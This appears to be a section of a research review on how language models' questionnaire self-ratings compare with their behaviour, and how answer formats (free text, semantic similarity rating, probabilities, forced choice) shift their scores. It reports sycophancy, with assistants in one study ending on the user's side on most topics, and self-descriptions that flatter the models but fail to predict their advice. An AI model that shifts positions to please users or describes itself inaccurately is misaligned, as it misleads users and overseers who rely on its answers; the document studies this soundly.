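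Giving advice is closer to what chat models do every day. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as statements about advice, such as recommending that an upset person try to see the other side. Twenty-five models rated these from 1 to 7 and then advised users in 2,262 matching scenarios, each with two possible actions. The researchers compared the ratings with the advice only in scenarios on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so that a model would not contradict its self-rating just because one action was obviously right.

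All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is only limited evidence against the sincere-report explanation, because a rating of 3 does not imply that a model will choose the impulsive action in under half of all dilemmas, and the prompt required models to commit to one action. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others, which is stronger evidence against the explanation.

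### Checking whether answers are usable

Before clinical psychologists interpret a personality test, they check its validity scales, which detect distorted patterns such as giving the same answer throughout or claiming improbable virtues. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted the idea to models' reports of confidence. Twenty models answered 524 test items and, after nearly every answer, chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The checks flag, for example, a model that keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers or withdraws at least half of its right ones.

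DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and the smallest Gemma failed. Qwen kept 97% of its wrong answers. The correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being right averaged 0.18 in the other 16 models and −0.20 in the four that failed.

Cacioli presents this difference as independent proof that the checks work, but part of it is built in. One check flags any model that withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right has the same sign as

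P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right),

so every model that fails this check must have a negative correlation. Three of the four did fail it. The average of 0.18 is also weak, so passing the checks does not make a model's confidence a good guide to whether it is right.

Trait ratings have no answer key, so only some of these checks carry over to Likert items. A check for fixed answers would reject the questionnaire in which o3 rated all 40 items 3, and pairs of opposite statements would reveal a model that agrees with both, but a consistently flattering self-description would pass both checks. Acquiescence was small on the items that Contreras retained, where forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages within a factor differed by at most 0.22 points, yet the ratings still did not predict behaviour.

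### Choices between tasks and conversations with users

Questions about preferences, like those in the 22-model self-modification survey, are harder to check against behaviour, but a real preference should at least stay the same when the answer format changes. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a set of twelve, which included designing a water filter, engineering a lethal virus and doing nothing. A rating for each task was estimated from these choices with the formula that reward models use for raters' preferences, with doing nothing fixed at zero. The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that required a choice.

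For both models and both formats, the same tasks rated above doing nothing and the same tasks rated below it. The size of the ratings changed with the format, sometimes by more than chance would explain. The rating of two tasks in sequence correlated with the sum of their separate ratings. However, Haiku preferred many tasks to doing nothing when they were offered singly, but preferred doing nothing when the same tasks were offered in sequence. These results suggest that the models have stable likes and dislikes of uncertain strength. But the models never carried out the tasks, and a model that chose whatever sounded good would also put the water filter task above the virus task every time.

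In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which the structured format did not allow. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against questionnaires in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. They argue that requiring a number hides a model's refusal to take sides, and that a questionnaire without a user can't show whether a model adopts the user's opinion.

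Nogueira and colleagues instead use a five-turn conversation in which another model plays the user. They tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to vaccine safety. When the user pressed for an opinion, the median assistant ended up on the user's side on 50% of topics. When the user argued a side without asking for an opinion, this rose to 79%. They describe the increase as two- to threefold, but these medians differ by a factor of only about 1.6.

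Both conditions were conversations, so the study does not measure how much a questionnaire answer would differ from the position the assistant took in either one. Some of the change in position may be reasonable, since the assistant heard five turns of argument for one side. But an assistant that ends up on opposite sides with different users has no single position that a rating could describe. Traits could vary in the same way, so a high rating for honesty might be accurate when a user asks a neutral question and wrong when the user insists on a particular answer.

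## What happens to the scores when the answer format changes

A rating combines a judgement with a choice of number, and the explanations differ over which goes wrong. If models judge things much as people do but handle numbers badly, their answers in words should be about as favourable and as varied as people's. If training has made their judgement too favourable, their answers in words will be too favourable as well. Researchers have replaced the single number with free text, a probability for each option, or choices between statements. Each of these formats affects the scores in its own way, so a more human-looking result doesn't by itself prove that choosing a number was the problem.

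### From a sentence to a scale point

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, asked models for a sentence instead of a number. Their method, semantic similarity rating, converts the sentence to a five-point scale in four steps:

1. The model reads a persona and a product description, then writes briefly how likely it is to buy the product.
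2. An embedding program turns this answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The same program produces vectors for five anchor sentences, one per scale point, from an unlikely purchase to a likely one. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the answer is to each anchor.
4. A formula turns the five similarities into probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5.

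If s(r) is the similarity to the anchor for rating r, and s(min) is the lowest of the five similarities, the formula is

p(r) = (s(r) − s(min)) / Σ (s(k) − s(min)),

where the sum runs over all five ratings k. The table works through an answer such as "I'd probably try it", with invented similarities.

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
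| 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 28% |

The average is 3.9. The subtraction is necessary because sentences about the same topic get similar vectors even when their meanings are opposite. Without it, each rating would get between 18% and 23%, and the average would be 3.1 for an answer that clearly leans towards buying. Maier and colleagues repeated the calculation with six sets of anchors and averaged the results.

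The formula itself produces some of the spread. If every simulated customer wrote this sentence, the method would still report answers from 2 to 5. The formula also keeps averages away from the top of the scale. If an answer's similarity to the anchors rises in equal steps from the lowest anchor to the highest, the five ratings get probabilities of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The average rating is then 4.0, even though the answer most resembles the anchor for 5.

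### Would you buy this body wash?

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In these surveys, 9,300 people in the United States had rated how likely they were to buy the product, from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.0. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, answered as these people, using details such as age, location and income. The models gave either a number (direct rating) or a short text. A fresh copy of the same model then converted the text to a number (follow-up rating), or the researchers converted it using semantic similarity rating.

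The researchers compared the models' answers with people's by calculating, for each scale point, the share of answers at or below it. Similarity is 1 minus the largest gap between the models' share and people's. Suppose 5% of people choose 1, 5% choose 2, 15% choose 3, 40% choose 4 and 35% choose 5. If a model always answers 3, all its answers are at or below 3, compared with 25% of people's. This is the largest gap, 0.75, so the model's similarity is 0.25.

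The second measure is how well the models ranked the products. It is the correlation between the models' and people's average ratings, divided by the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents, which is about the best any simulation could achieve.

| Model and method | Average rating | Similarity to people's answers | Ranking, as share of the attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
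| GPT-4o, direct | 2.96 | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, follow-up | 3.67 | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 3.77 | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, direct | 3.17 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini, follow-up | 3.33 | 0.59 | 92% |
| Gemini, semantic similarity | 3.51 | 0.80 | 91% |

In direct ratings, the models mostly answered 3, with an occasional 2 or 4, while most people chose 4 or 5. This scale compression made the models look less favourable than people. Changing the prompt to encourage higher scores made the models' ratings slightly more similar to people's but worsened their ranking of the products, so the models raised their scores without getting better at distinguishing good products from bad ones.

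The follow-up ratings help separate the effect of writing in words from the effect of the formula. They account for about three-quarters of the gain in similarity for GPT-4o and about half for Gemini. The written answers therefore contained variation that the direct ratings had lost. But the follow-up prompt had to include examples of which statements deserve which rating, because without them the ratings bunched together again, even though the models had a clear sentence to score.

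The gain in ranking is less secure than the gain in similarity. The results in the table come from giving the models an image of each product concept. With only the text description, GPT-4o's direct ratings reached 89.6% of the attainable correlation, compared with 82.5% for semantic similarity. The researchers also adjusted the anchors by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method could do worse on new ones. They work at PyMC Labs, which publishes the software for the method, and at Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, so both employers have an interest in the method's success.

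### A favourable lean without personas

Removing the personal details from the prompt made the models' ratings more favourable. The table gives average ratings for the text-only descriptions. The human average was 4.0.

| Model and method | With personal details | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, follow-up | 3.39 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 3.63 | 3.92 |
| Gemini, follow-up | 3.57 | 4.26 |
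| Gemini, semantic similarity | 3.52 | 3.90 |

On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's follow-up average rose from 5.8 to 8.2, while people averaged 7.0. The personas' incomes may explain part of the difference, because most of the available income descriptions suggested budget problems, and GPT-4o reacted strongly to one of them. When a persona gave them no such reason to hesitate, the models wrote enthusiastic answers.

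Semantic similarity rating largely hides this tendency towards favourable ratings. When the prompts leave out personal details, its averages are close to people's 4.0, but the formula also gives 4.0 for any answer whose similarity scores rise evenly across the scale. Without those details, the distributions matched people's better than before (0.91 for both models), but GPT-4o's product ranking fell from 82.5% to 47.4% of the attainable correlation. A model can therefore reproduce the overall pattern of people's answers while predicting poorly which products they prefer.

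The follow-up averages are evidence that the judgement itself leans favourable, provided the model converting the text to a number doesn't inflate the rating. Vera Pichardo (2026) tested this kind of conversion in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 69 survey questions in five styles, producing 345 texts, each intended to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude, GPT-4o and a version of semantic similarity rating then scored the texts. An error is the score minus the intended rating.

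| Rater | Average error | Variance of errors | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.23 | 0.21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Semantic similarity | +0.08 | 0.87 | 50% |

Both models scored the texts slightly low, so there is no sign that models inflate scores when they read a written answer. Claude did not favour its own writing either, since GPT-4o scored it a little higher than Claude did.

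Vera Pichardo treats the models' small error variance, about a quarter of that for semantic similarity, as a form of compression that makes ratings look too precise. But these are errors relative to the intended rating, so a small variance is a sign of accuracy. The average squared error combines both columns:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of errors.

This gives 0.27 for Claude and 0.88 for semantic similarity. A rater that compressed the scale would score texts written for a 1 too high and texts written for a 5 too low. Claude's average error was near zero at both ends of the scale and largest for texts written for a 2, which it scored 0.66 too low.

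That error may have come from Claude writing harsher texts than a 2 called for, rather than from the scoring. No human readers rated the texts. On 69 answers written by a person, Claude matched the reference score 87% of the time and semantic similarity matched it 65% of the time. Eight of Claude's nine mistakes were one point too low. One researcher set all the reference scores and considered about a fifth of them debatable.

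Semantic similarity rating removes the model's preference for certain digits, but its results depend heavily on the anchors and also on the embedding program. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied" with everyday descriptions of frustration or delight raised the share of exact matches from 53% to 82%. On the full set, accuracy ranged from 90% for questions about satisfaction to 33% for questions about importance. A different embedding program raised overall accuracy to 77%. Answers with similar meanings can also express different preferences. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) provides some evidence that vectors tuned to people's preferences track their Likert ratings more closely than ordinary vectors do.

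### Asking for probabilities instead of one answer

Scores can have a narrow spread even if the model's estimates for a population are exactly right. Suppose that, among people with a certain description, 30% would answer 3, 50% would answer 4 and 20% would answer 5. A model that estimates these shares correctly but must give one answer per persona can reasonably choose 4 for all of a hundred such personas. Asking for the probability of each answer recovers the variation without free-text answers.

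In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the two requests in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured the difference between models' and people's answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. On questions from an American social survey, asking for probabilities reduced the difference from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for the three models that usually gave usable probabilities.

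The models still predicted individuals' answers poorly, and none beat a table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. They also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in a model's answers.

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tested eight ways of obtaining answers from ten open-weight models on four political surveys. Having models state a probability for each option generally reproduced the spread of answers within groups well. Having them write freely and then classifying the text was no better overall than having them choose directly from the options. However, three of the surveys asked how people had voted. On the only survey with a five-point scale, free text predicted individuals' answers slightly better than direct choice.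 The researchers had the same model classify the text, so they did not test semantic similarity rating.

These results suggest that asking for a single answer causes much of the narrow spread. We can learn little from them about positivity, because measures of the difference between two distributions do not show which one is more favourable. Tigre and Souto (2026) add in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* that a good match for a whole population can hide errors for the subgroups a company cares about. Their remedy, like the corrections for lenient model judges, requires answers from real people.

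### Ranking statements instead of rating them

With free text or probabilities, each item still gets its own score. A forced choice makes the model choose between items, so acquiescence cannot raise the score.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats using 120 statements about the five broad personality traits. Six models, now old, used a seven-point Likert scale to rate how well each statement described them as an AI. They also ranked the statements in groups of three, with each group covering three different traits, and saw each group in all six possible orders. For a forward-keyed statement, first place earned 1 point, second place 0 and third place −1. For reverse-keyed statements, first place earned −1 and third place 1.

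The Likert scale and the rankings gave similar profiles, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness, moderate openness, and low extraversion and neuroticism, but the rankings separated the traits more clearly. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were almost level on the Likert scale, but conscientiousness was ahead in most models' rankings. Extraversion was low to moderate on the Likert scale and much lower in the rankings. Li and colleagues suggest that social desirability had raised the Likert score for extraversion, since models have no social life.

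The similar profile is some evidence that the ratings reflect more than a habit of agreeing. It is weaker evidence against social desirability, because statements in the same group could differ by up to two points on a ten-point desirability scale, so a model could still rank them by how good they sound. Okada and colleagues used much more closely matched pairs.

Li and colleagues also report that the rankings were more consistent, but their two measures of consistency are not comparable. For the Likert scale they used

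consistency = 1 − |forward-keyed average − flipped reverse-keyed average| / 7.

For the rankings, they counted how often the model placed the same statement of a pair higher across the six orders.

| Model | Likert | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| GLM-4 9B | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

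A model that ranked statements at random would score about 0.66 on the ranking measure, because by chance one of the two statements usually comes out ahead more than half the time. The Likert measure is based on Sühr and colleagues' agree bias, so a model that always answered 4 would score a perfect 1. Llama's 0.33 means that its forward-keyed and flipped reverse-keyed averages differed by 4.7 points out of a possible 6. That is a severe response bias, but the measure does not distinguish a bias towards agreeing from one towards disagreeing. The ranking scores show that the order of the statements had little effect on the better models, but they do not measure whether those models' answers to opposite statements were consistent.

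### Choices between pairs

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ranks what models value in its *AI Values Dashboard* by having them choose between two options, the simplest kind of forced choice. It asks models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, for example, which of two people, companies or countries they would rather see gain influence. The method follows Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025).

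Each pair appears in both orders, so a preference for the first option cancels out. A statistical model then assigns each option the strength that best fits all the choices, using the same formula that reward models use for raters' preferences. If option A's strength is 1 higher than option B's, the language model should choose A about 73% of the time. The dashboard converts strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a difference of 1 becomes about 174 points.

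The formula contains only the difference between two strengths, so adding 5 to every strength doesn't change the predicted choices. A model that would rate every company on the list highly can therefore produce the same ranking as one that would rate them all poorly. Likewise, someone who would rate three personality statements 9, 8 and 7 ranks them in the same order as someone who would rate them 3, 2 and 1. Forced choice removes a general positivity bias from the scores, but it also removes a justified high opinion, and the scores can't be used to tell which of the two was present.

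Refusals can also indicate how favourably a model rates the options, since a model that would rate both poorly may decline to choose. However, the dashboard excludes refusals from its count.

A neutral option can supply the missing zero point. In the earlier experiment with twelve tasks, this option was "doing nothing". *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues that also located a zero point, which let them separate the experiences a model favoured from those it disfavoured. Across 42 models, scores from pairwise choices correlated with the models' self-reports at 0.47 on average. Ratings and choices evidently share some information, but neither can replace the other. A preference for whatever sounds good could affect both measures and produce part of this correlation.

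### Matching the format to the purpose

A probability for each option is the best-supported answer format for estimating how a population's answers would spread. It takes less computation than free text, and Ahnert and colleagues' results favour it over most alternatives. Researchers still need some human answers to the same kind of question, because an estimate can have a realistic spread but the wrong average or the wrong differences between groups.

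Free text is useful when the reasons matter as well as the score. In the purchase study, the simulated customers raised specific objections about price and effectiveness that a rating of 3 would not have revealed. Vera Pichardo's evidence suggests that having a model rate the text directly is more accurate for individual answers, while Maier and colleagues found that scoring by semantic similarity gave more realistic distributions for the products they studied. A sensible check would be to use both methods and read the answers where the two scores differ.

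Pairwise choices suit questions about ranking, such as which of several essays is best or which value a model puts first. Each pair should appear in both orders, and when a model is describing itself, the options also need to sound equally good. When the question is whether something is good enough, the comparison must include a neutral option or an example of known quality.

Measuring positivity bias requires rating scales, because they preserve how high or low the scores are. The test should include forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, flattering and unflattering wording for each item, and people's ratings of the same things. Correcting for how likely the model is to choose each answer regardless of the question can remove a preference for certain digits while keeping the scale. If the model's ratings are still higher than people's when it answers in words, and a separate rater also reads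 those words as more favourable, the bias probably comes from the model's judgement.
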